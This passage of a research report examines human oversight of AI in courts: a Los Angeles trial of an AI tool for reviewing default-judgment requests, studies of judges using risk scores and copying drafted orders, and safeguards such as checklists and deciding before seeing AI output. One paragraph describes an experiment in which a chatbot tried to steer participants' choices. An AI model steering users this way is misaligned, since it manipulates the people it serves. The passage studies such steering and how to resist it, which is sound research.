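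The table shows how often each group, and the tool by itself, gave the right answer.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone | Time saved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
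| Chain of title (who has owned the debt) | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. To check these, a reviewer has to search many pages for a date, an amount or an address, and confirming a fact on a cited page is much quicker than finding it. The time savings were significant for every requirement except chain of title and the debtor's agreement. The agreement is usually in one obvious place, so citations save little searching. Chain of title takes more reasoning, because the reviewer still has to follow the debt from one owner to the next and notice if a sale is undocumented, even with citations to the documented sales.

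Worledge and colleagues think their study may be the first to show meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy when people use AI for a legal task. The highlighting experiment with law students, for example, showed a gain only in speed.

### Fewer false alarms, and a few more defects found

Most requirements in most files were satisfied, which makes an accuracy of 94% less impressive. The 204 evaluations involved 1,428 decisions about individual requirements, and only 89 of these concerned a real defect. Someone who approved everything without opening a file would have made 89 mistakes, compared with 91 for the students with the tool and 167 for those without it.

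Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the tool protects defendants, and the number of defects found is a better one. The counts can be calculated from the percentages that Worledge and colleagues published.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without the tool | Found with the tool | False alarms without the tool | False alarms with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
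| Balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| All requirements | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

The tool helped students find eight more defects, raising the share they found from 75% to 84%. Six of the eight involved the requirement that the company not request more than it claimed in its complaint. Students with the tool did no better on chain of title, where both groups missed half the defects, and found one fewer problem with the debtor's address. Differences of one or two defects could easily be due to chance.

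Nearly 90% of the improvement in accuracy came from cutting false alarms by almost half. Fewer false alarms still help a court, because a wrong objection delays a valid claim and makes more work for the attorney, who may have to review the file again. *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes courts reviewing the same default request repeatedly while the plaintiff waits. In signal detection terms, the tool raised the students' sensitivity from about 1.9 to 2.6 across all requirements and barely changed their threshold for objecting.

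There is less evidence about the most serious errors. Only 11 of the 204 evaluations involved a major defect that should have prevented the judgment. Students without the tool rejected eight of these and students with it rejected nine. One more rejection isn't enough to show that the tool would prevent many wrongful judgments.

Even without AI, the students found most of the major defects, while the court had caught none of the six in its sample. The students took only about two minutes longer per file than the attorneys' average. But they had a checklist of requirements, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and they had just been trained to look for exactly these problems. They were also much more willing to object, and wrongly found a major defect in 18% of sound cases. A court that copied their approach without the tool would catch more bad claims but also reject many sound ones.

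### What the student added to the tool

The Default Assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using the tool were about one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone on six requirements and about two points less accurate on the seventh, which was whether the request matched the complaint. Over all 1,428 decisions, the tool alone made 106 mistakes and the students using it made 91. The researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant.

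The net gain was small even though the students caught most of the tool's 106 mistakes (at least 54), according to Worledge and colleagues. If so, at least 39 of the students' 91 mistakes were on points where the tool was right. Some of these could be requirements that a student ran out of time to answer, and in the rest the student overruled the tool when it was right.

A catch rate of more than half is higher than the 37.5% in Recchia and colleagues' experiment with difficult quiz questions. The citations may explain part of the difference, because a student who doubted a recommendation could check the cited page. The students here were also trained for the task.

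The researchers also looked for over-reliance on the tool. No student reviewed the same file both with and without it, so they used the unaided group to estimate how the others would have done alone. On the points the tool got wrong, the unaided students tended to be right slightly more often, so some students with the tool had apparently accepted mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. This affected few cases for any one requirement, but it showed up across the requirements. The researchers concluded that over-reliance is hard to eliminate, even in a tool designed to make checking easy.

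The benefits of following good advice outweighed these losses, because the tool was right far more often than it was wrong. But wrongly approving a bad claim is much worse for a defendant than wrongly flagging a sound one, since a careless attorney who follows the tool would let a company take part of someone's wages rather than just cause a delay. The analysis of over-reliance counts both kinds of error together. The published results for the tool alone also give only its accuracy, so they don't show whether it would have found more or fewer defects than the 75 that the students found with its help.

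A court that cared only about average accuracy might wonder whether a gain of one percentage point justifies human review of every file. The trial can't answer that question, partly because the students were beginners. An experienced attorney might correct more of the tool's mistakes and overrule less of its good advice, but might also have seen so many routine files that he or she stops checking them.

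### How far the results apply to the court

Law students are a reasonable choice for this test because many become law clerks, and the court is considering having clerks review these requests. The files were real and no errors had been added, so defects were about as rare as they are in practice. This made them harder to find than in experiments where half the answers are wrong.

The effect of the ten-minute limit is harder to assess. Worledge and colleagues argue that it may have made the tool look less useful than it would be in court, because unaided reviewers with only four minutes would miss more. They also point out that the time saved might disappear if both groups used all the time they had. But students with the tool took more than four minutes on average, so a four-minute limit would have cut some of their checks short. They might then have accepted more recommendations without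 opening the cited pages, as people under time pressure did in the alien medicine puzzles.

The website recorded unanswered requirements as satisfied, which could also have affected the comparison. Students without the tool were slower, so they probably left more requirements unanswered. Any defects among these would count as misses, exaggerating the tool's advantage in finding defects. These students would also have had fewer false alarms than if they had answered every requirement. The researchers don't report how many answers the website filled in.

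The answer key was imperfect too. Before the majority vote, pairs of research assistants agreed 88% of the time on the date of last payment and 92% of the time on the balance. After correcting for chance agreement, the researchers rate both results as only moderate, so some of the mistakes they attribute to students or the tool may be mistakes in the key. The people who built the tool also designed the trial, though they worked closely with the court and published enough detail for others to recalculate the results.

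GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. But reviewers might catch a smaller share of them, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The single session is a more important limitation. Two or three hours with a tool gives a student little time to become complacent, while a court attorney could see thousands of its recommendations in a year. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that long-term use could lead attorneys to rely on the tool too much or trust it too little.

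The team also tested whether the tool treated defendants differently according to their names. When the team replaced the names in 155 files with ones that suggested different races and genders, the tool's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The test didn't examine whether human reviewers were more willing to approve a judgment against some defendants than others.

### Which numbers to quote

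An earlier draft from May 2026, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), covers 217 evaluations per group instead of 204 and reports a 5.6% improvement in accuracy relative to the unaided students, instead of 6.0%. In the draft, students with the tool found slightly fewer defects than unaided students on two requirements, the address and the balance. The later version excluded some files, including two that did not involve debt buyers, and students with the tool no longer found fewer defects on the balance. There were so few defects that removing a handful of cases can change whether the tool appears to help or hurt.

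In July 2026 Pew Charitable Trusts was still citing numbers from the draft, writing that AI-supported review could reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%. These were the largest statistically significant gains for any single requirement, and they came from two different requirements, the balance and the date of last payment. The average time saving was about 26% in both versions. In the June version, total errors fell by about 46%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. A court administrator who read only Pew's sentence could easily conclude that the tool had halved the number of wrongful judgments.

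### The planned year in court

In the May draft, Worledge and colleagues described a year-long study at the court that would include live work and precede any permanent deployment. The June version also announces a year-long study, which would examine the long-term and downstream effects of using the tool in default judgment review, but it doesn't mention permanent deployment.

The project has since received more money through a grant from Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research with public bodies and other partners. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced the grant in August. Grants of this type last up to three years. The Default Assistant is one of three projects that the team is "piloting and evaluating" with the money. Stanford Impact Labs' project page, *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, also says the tool is in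 a pilot and will be rigorously evaluated in real court settings.

Neither page makes clear whether attorneys are already using the tool on live requests, when the year-long study starts or whether it will have a comparison group. The team is running a randomised trial at the court, but it tests a redesigned notice for tenants facing eviction. No results from the Default Assistant's pilot appear to have been published.

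Using AI across a whole court would also create a risk that a trial of separate reviewers can't measure. Schwartz, who thinks default requests suit AI because much of the checking is structured, warns that a mistake built into a court-wide tool would recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. The risk is especially high in debt collection because a few companies file so many of the cases. In the four states with data, a single debt buyer filed 23% of the debt lawsuits in 2025, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. If a tool misread the layout of that company's account statements, the same error could affect almost a quarter of the files.

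The court will also have to decide how to use any time it saves. A 26% saving on a four-minute review is about one minute, or some 500 hours a year. According to Worledge and colleagues, several of its judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of second-hand evidence, even though this would make manual review slower. The court could use the saved minute for that extra check. It could also handle 35% more requests without hiring anyone, but each file would then get less attention than it does now.

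## What judges do with algorithmic advice and heavy dockets

The law students in Los Angeles used an AI tool for a single session, but American criminal courts have given judges risk scores for decades, and researchers have studied how real decisions changed as a result. Judges often disregard the scores, but that doesn't mean they have checked them, and judges who override a tool can make worse decisions than the tool would have. Studies of busy judges who had no AI suggest that judges short of time rely on whatever ruling or draft is already in front of them.

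### What a risk score tells a judge

Most risk scores come from a checklist. A court employee or probation officer adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and past convictions, and the total puts the defendant in a risk band. Under the formula that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, a total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

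Researchers often measure a score's accuracy by how well it ranks people. They compare pairs of defendants, one who later offended or missed court and one who did not, and calculate how often the first has the higher score. Guessing at random would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six tools used before trial, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at the top of that range, a tool would rank more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

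A judge can't directly check whether a risk score is correct. Suppose the tool puts a defendant in a group of whom 30% miss a court date. Nobody knows at the hearing whether he will miss one, and if he later does, that doesn't make the score wrong. The judge can check the inputs, such as the number of past convictions, and can consider facts that the checklist leaves out, though some of those facts only seem informative. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of information that only the judge has. They count the defendant's demeanour and the judge's own fatigue as noise.

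One review finds that algorithmic scores have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest judges over-rely on them or use them as shortcuts. In a laboratory study it covers, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small in their review, but if a court had been locking up half of its defendants, that ratio would bring the share down to about 39%. More than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, though, so the estimate is weak evidence in either direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose the studies for their review through targeted searches instead of an exhaustive one, and most of those studies come from the United States. They left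 out tools for legal research and drafting.

### One judge in Wisconsin, with and without the score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in a real court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

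A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on, while in odd-numbered cases the judge received nothing from the tool. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the arrested person's job, family or record. The analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial.

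Counts published by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how far the recommendation moved the judge:

| What the tool recommended | Judge required cash bail without seeing the recommendation | Judge required cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

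The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the score, but that looks like the rate for cases where the judge did not see it.) The overall share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it, because the judge became stricter when the tool recommended cash bail and more lenient when it didn't.

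It is harder to tell whether the decisions became more accurate, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues got around this by using the random assignment, which should give both groups about the same share of people who would have misbehaved if released on a signature bond. That share is unknown, but it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's, so the researchers could estimate the difference without knowing either rate.

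The researchers found no significant improvement, and the raw counts were also similar. The judge released 705 people on signature bonds without seeing a score, and 218 of them missed a court date. By coincidence, the judge also released 705 people after seeing a score, and 221 of them missed a court date.

The tool alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while the judge required it in 25%, and many of the extra people would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse too.

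The trial is a weak basis for generalising about judges because only one took part, according to Raji and Liu. They also suspect that showing the score in only half the cases reduced its influence. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike may give little weight to a score that is missing from half the files. If so, scores would have a larger effect in a court that provided them in every case.

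### A ticked box in Virginia

Virginia provides evidence from many judges over several years. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, aiming to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison or shorten their time there. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the cover sheet that judges received. It showed the recommended sentencing range and, directly beneath, a box that a probation officer or prosecutor ticked if the defendant had scored below the cutoff. Judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. But for defendants with a tick, both the usual range and the lighter alternative counted as within the guidelines, so a judge could ignore the tick without explanation.

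Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it, since the two groups were otherwise very similar. Defendants with a tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly noticed the box, but they followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one and seemed to rely on it less over time.

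The score changed who went to prison more than how many people did. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after 2002 and found no net change in incarceration or sentence length. Judges became more lenient towards people with a tick but apparently harsher towards people without one. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

When judges departed from the tool's advice, it was often because they thought a sentence should do more than prevent reoffending. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added nine. Young people do reoffend more, so the points for age made the prediction more accurate. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who ignores a 19-year-old's high score may accept the prediction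 and still think that prison would be unjust. It would be a mistake to count that decision as either a caught error or a failure to use the tool.

The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strict obedience to the tool would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. The judges' discretion protected young defendants, but judges were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores.

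### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a much larger effect than the review's summary suggests. Kentucky judges already had a risk level for each defendant when the state began adding a recommendation in June 2011. The recommendation was not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The way the score was calculated did not change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

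Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk ones. Part of this rise could have come from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had not been doing. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk.

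Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors at all. Any judge could see they were low-risk, yet decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. The recommendation must have changed something other than the judge's estimate of the risk. Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can deflect blame by pointing to a recommendation the state designed.

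Virginia's score for sex offenders provides some support for this explanation. The state added the score to its guidelines so that judges could give longer sentences to people with high scores, and did not recommend leniency. Yet people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter on average after the state introduced the score. Several judges had told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. A low score may have made judges feel safe enough to be lenient.

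Elections seem to make judges more likely to follow algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. The judges' skill at reading scores is unlikely to have changed that quickly, so they were probably following the advice because it was safer for them.

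Albright's result is compatible with some earlier findings of small effects, partly because the studies measured different things. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, a US legal organisation, reported that reforms in both Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Changing the type of bail can leave the number of people in jail much the same, for example if the defendants who avoided money bail could have paid it. The brief also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools, so a small average effect can hide the difference between judges who followed nearly every recommendation and those who followed very few.

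### Overrides that made decisions worse

Judges who often override an algorithm may be thinking for themselves, but their overrides may still be poor decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested the quality of judges' overrides in bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. This removes most of the uncertainty about what judges were trying to achieve, which complicates the results from Virginia.

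A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Any remaining difference came from which people the judge chose to release. Since courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, the researchers could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

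On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

A simple example shows how random overrides do harm. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 people, of whom 15% would misbehave, and detaining others, of whom 30% would. A judge detains 200 people picked at random from the first group and releases 200 from the second instead. The detentions prevent 30 cases of misconduct, but the releases add 60. Overruling the tool 400 times looks like close supervision, but the judge hasn't distinguished the tool's mistakes from its correct recommendations. In signal detection theory, this is a sensitivity of zero.

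The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

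The stronger judges did not differ from the others in years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court therefore can't assume that its senior judges are its best reviewers.

These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, but the studies tested different tools and made different comparisons. The Dane County tool did worse partly because it recommended cash bail for many more people than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of difference by holding the release rate constant. A judge could easily be better than a tool at setting the general level of strictness but worse at choosing which individuals to release.

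### Sums that someone got wrong

Risk-score studies rarely show whether judges notice a plain mistake in the advice, because a prediction is seldom plainly wrong at the time. Worksheet errors under sentencing guidelines are more like errors in a summary or a translation. Someone fills in a worksheet about the offence and the defendant's record, and the total determines a recommended sentence, but sometimes the person adds it up wrongly.

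Albright describes a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012), who used these worksheet errors as a natural experiment. An error could give two defendants with similar cases different recommendations. The economists found that mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences people received.

The wrong totals made a difference, so judges evidently missed some errors that they could have found by redoing the sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study as evidence of anchoring. The finding doesn't establish what share of the errors the judges caught, but it does show that their freedom to depart from advice offers limited protection when they have no particular reason to suspect the advice is wrong.

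### From a number to a page of text

The judge receives a score in addition to the police account and the lawyers' arguments. The Dane County judge could assess each case without the tool, and did so in half of them. A judge who relies on a summary instead of the file has no independent view of the case, and would have no basis for a decision without the summary.

Judges can disagree with a defendant's high score without knowing what is wrong with it, because it may seem too harsh for the person in the courtroom. That kind of reaction can't alert them to a fact that a summary leaves out.

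Disagreeing with a draft order also takes more work. Virginia's judges could ignore a tick without extra effort, and did so more than half the time, whereas a judge who rejects a draft order has to write another. If most judges catch few errors even when disagreeing is easy, as Angelova and colleagues' results suggest, there is little reason to expect them to catch more when it takes an hour.

Blame could work differently for drafted text than for risk recommendations. A risk recommendation protects a judge because the public can see that an official tool supported the release. A draft that the public never sees offers no such protection, which gives the judge a reason to read it carefully, although a busy judge also wants to save time by reading it quickly.

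Decide-first drafting is closer to the use of scores, because the judge already has a view to compare with the draft. The studies of scores give some reason to think that such a judge is unlikely to abandon a settled view because a tool suggests another. They provide much less evidence about someone who starts from the tool's version of the facts.

Court records contain both the score's recommendation and the judge's decision, so researchers can see when a judge disagreed with the score. When a judge accepts a faulty summary, the records show only a decision that looks normal. The risk-score studies' finding of no over-reliance is real, but it comes from a kind of advice where agreement and disagreement are both easy to count.

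### Judges with too many cases and no AI

Bail decisions are among the fastest that courts make, and the hearings usually last minutes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise research on how judges make these decisions. A 1975 study found that judges appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, although judges say they weigh many factors, including the charges and the defendant's record, work and local ties. In a later experiment, a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, and data from two British courts showed a similar pattern.

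Bail judges often set risk scores aside, but these findings suggest that they followed prosecutors closely. One possible reason is that a prosecutor is in the courtroom and can argue back. The prosecutor has also offered a specific answer to the question the judge must settle in the next few minutes. An AI draft cannot argue in the courtroom, but it too supplies a complete answer.

In *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), the legal scholar Bert Huang examined how a sudden increase in caseload affects review. In the early 2000s the US immigration appeals board began to decide cases much faster, and many of the people who lost took their cases to the federal courts of appeals. Most of the added cases went to the Second Circuit, based in New York, and the Ninth Circuit, based in San Francisco. Huang found that these two courts became less likely to overturn trial judges' rulings in ordinary civil appeals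 unrelated to immigration.

Appeal judges check someone else's work, as reviewers of AI output do, so Huang's result is directly relevant to AI review. Upholding a ruling is the default and usually takes less effort than explaining why it is wrong. The immigration cases left appeal judges less time for civil appeals, but were no reason to think that trial judges in those regions had become more accurate. The fall in reversals is therefore what one would expect if busier judges accepted more of the rulings they reviewed.

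The drop in reversals doesn't show how many errors the judges missed. Some of the reversals that no longer happened might themselves have been mistakes. The reversal rate would fall whether the judges had raised their threshold for objecting or become less able to detect errors. A court that tracked only how often its judges rejected AI drafts would face the same uncertainty.

Christoph Engel and Keren Weinshall studied what happened when some Israeli judges had their caseloads cut. The judges put more work into their remaining cases. This suggests that heavy caseloads had kept them from doing work they were willing to do, and that judges could use some of the time an AI tool saves to make better decisions, provided the court doesn't fill that time with more cases.

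### Signing the prosecutor's draft

Judges have long signed text that someone else wrote. In many American courts, the judge asks one or both sides for a proposed order and may sign it, change it or write another. A judge using an AI drafting tool has almost exactly the same choice.

Jordan Steiker and colleagues studied death-penalty cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a death sentence, a prisoner can ask a state judge to review whether the trial was fair, for example because the defence lawyer failed to investigate. The judge has to make findings of fact, which the prosecution and defence can each propose. The judges mostly adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings word for word.

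A judge who copies a document may still have read it, considered both versions, and agreed with every line of one. But that becomes hard to believe when a judge repeatedly copies long documents. If a document contains 100 findings and a careful judge has a 2% chance of changing each one, the chance of leaving the whole document untouched is about 13%. A careful judge should therefore edit most documents of this length, even when the drafts are good.

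Haste may not be the main cause of the copying, since a judge in a capital case has a strong reason to take the time. Judges may also have trusted local prosecutors more than defence lawyers, or wanted to uphold a sentence that the court had already imposed. The Harris County cases show that a grave decision and an identifiable judge are not enough to make someone rework a ready draft, but they can't show how much of the copying a lighter caseload would have prevented.

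In some respects the judges had better protection against errors than a judge with an AI draft would have. They knew the prosecution had written the document to win, and the defence could point out mistakes and supply a competing version. A draft from a court's own tool seems neutral and comes without a competing version, so the judge has fewer warnings about where it is wrong.

The proposed findings are a better guide than risk scores to how judges will treat AI drafts, because they are complete texts that a judge can adopt with a signature. In the field studies of risk scores, judges disagreed with the advice in a quarter to more than half of cases. The Harris County judges, who were given finished documents, rarely changed a word.

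### What judges report and what they catch

In the focus groups for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, one participant said that judges have to check everything that goes out in their names because they are personally responsible for it. Most participants seemed to have that principle in mind when they discussed AI. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen also suggest that AI drafting may make more sense in trial courts than in the highest courts, because trial courts have many more cases and may spend less time on writing.

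The discussions recorded judges' views of their work and did not test how many errors they find. Field studies of risk scores can't supply that number either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review those tools partly because a missed court date or a new arrest gives researchers a relatively clear outcome to compare with the prediction. Legal opinions have no comparable event that shows whether they were correct.

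Many errors in court documents are clear-cut, such as a payment that doesn't appear in the bank statement or a cited case that doesn't support the point. Researchers could insert a known number of such errors, including omissions, into AI summaries or drafts, give them to sitting judges and clerks along with the real files, and count how many errors the participants correct. To reflect a heavy docket, the researchers would have to set the time per file at what the court actually allows.

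## Measures that could make review more reliable

To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, a court has to change what reviewers see, what they look for or how much time they have. Courts already use some of these measures, while others exist only in experiments or proposals.

| Measure | Use in courts so far |
|---|---|
| Recording a view before seeing the output | Some judges decide before they ask for a draft, but recording the view is only a proposal |
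| Checklist of separate questions | Researchers used one in the Los Angeles trial, but the court's standard procedure has none |
| Automatic citation check | At least two US federal judges' chambers use one |
| Second reader | Judge Wingate in Mississippi requires one for every draft |
| Random re-review | Researchers did it once in Los Angeles; India's draft requires audits of tools, not of reviewers |
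| Planted errors, daily limits on files | Apparently none |
| Training | New York requires it, as would India's draft; feedback on missed errors is a proposal |
| Disclosure to the parties | One UK tribunal judge volunteered it; India's draft would require it for some uses |

### Writing down a view first

The judge in the builder's case could read the file and note that the homeowner seems to have paid half the bill before opening the tool's draft. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For example, a doctor might have to consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

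In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to discourage people from accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking. Online workers looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. They either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. When the suggestion was wrong, these participants followed it 48% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time, compared with 64% and 8% for people who saw it at once. People without AI answered 49% of the same questions correctly, so the three measures recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Participants who liked the system more also did worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a design by asking staff which one they prefer.

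*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to court work to test whether people judge more accurately if they decide before seeing an AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one of the three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment, only 43% were right. The other group scored 34% at this step, and the difference could have been due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

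Answering before seeing the AI's advice gave longer-lasting protection in an experiment with 240 trainee teachers in China (Yan, 2026, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who had answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a right final answer when the AI's advice was misleading, and the order made no significant difference when the advice was right. Yan's participants may have resisted misleading advice better because they had recorded a reason as well as an answer, though the experiment didn't test this. A judge might therefore do better to write down the decisive fact and its page number as well as the result.

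Asking reviewers for more effort doesn't always make them more reliable. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A simple warning cut the share of steered choices from 72% to 54%, but a warning that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Letting reviewers decide when to see the AI's answer may not help either. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that 80 people comparing photographs were no more accurate overall when they could request the AI's answer than when they always saw it.

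Writing a line takes a minute at most, but forming a view requires reading the file. A judge who would read it anyway loses almost no time, whereas an attorney with four minutes for 55 pages can't read it all. Even the 30-second wait would add up to 250 hours a year across the 30,000 default judgment requests in Los Angeles, an eighth of the time attorneys there now have to review them.

Dominguez Braswell, a Colorado magistrate judge, suggests in *Invisible Judgments* (2026) that the software record a judge's tentative view after the first reading and show it again later. She thinks this step should take seconds, and she accepts that a bad design could harden a first impression instead of testing it. She also wants the stored views to have the same protection as a judge's private notes.

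A hurried attorney could open the summary first and copy its conclusion into the box meant for their own view. The software could prevent this by hiding the summary until the attorney has entered a view, though no software can distinguish a considered view from a guess. Hiding the summary would fit the advice for forensic mental health experts in *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), which recommends structured, external procedures because awareness of one's own bias isn't enough.

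### Checklists

A checklist replaces a general question, such as whether a debt file is in order, with specific ones, such as when the debtor last paid and which page proves it. It helps the attorney catch omissions because they have to look for the payment date even if the AI summary doesn't mention it.

Worledge and colleagues suspect that their checklist made even the students without AI more accurate, and they cite a study of surgical safety checklists. Both groups in their trial had the checklist, so the trial can't show how much it helped. A court could measure this cheaply by giving the checklist to only half its reviewers.

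A reviewer with four minutes to answer a dozen questions has 20 seconds for each, which makes it tempting to tick every box. Requiring a page number for each answer would take a little longer, but it would let someone else check the answer quickly. The form should also treat a blank answer as unchecked. The Los Angeles trial recorded blanks as satisfied, and in a live court that setting would result in approval of items the reviewer had no time to check.

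Checklists also go out of date. If the Los Angeles judges adopt the stricter reading of the hearsay rules that several of them are considering, someone will have to rewrite the questions. Worledge and colleagues warn that building a court's requirements into software can make them harder to change.

### Automatic citation checks

Software can look up every citation in a draft before the judge sees it and flag any whose name and number don't match a real case. For a memo with twelve cases, this would save a clerk about 12 minutes, minus the time needed to look into the flags. The clerk could use the time saved to read one of the cases.

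This check needs less experimental support than the others because looking up a case in a complete database is simple. It fails if a draft bypasses it, as happened with the withdrawn rulings in Mississippi and New Jersey. A filing system that rejected any order without a completed citation report would prevent that.

A clean report means only that the cited cases exist. A judge with no time to read them may take the report as proof that they support the draft, so it should state that nobody has checked what the cases say.

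### A second reader

A second reader checks the same output against the file, ideally without seeing the first reader's conclusions. If each reader independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. But the readers will often miss the same errors. Suppose 30 of 100 errors are omissions that neither can find because both read only the summary. If each catches 60 of the other 70, the pair catches about 69, so the second reader adds only nine.

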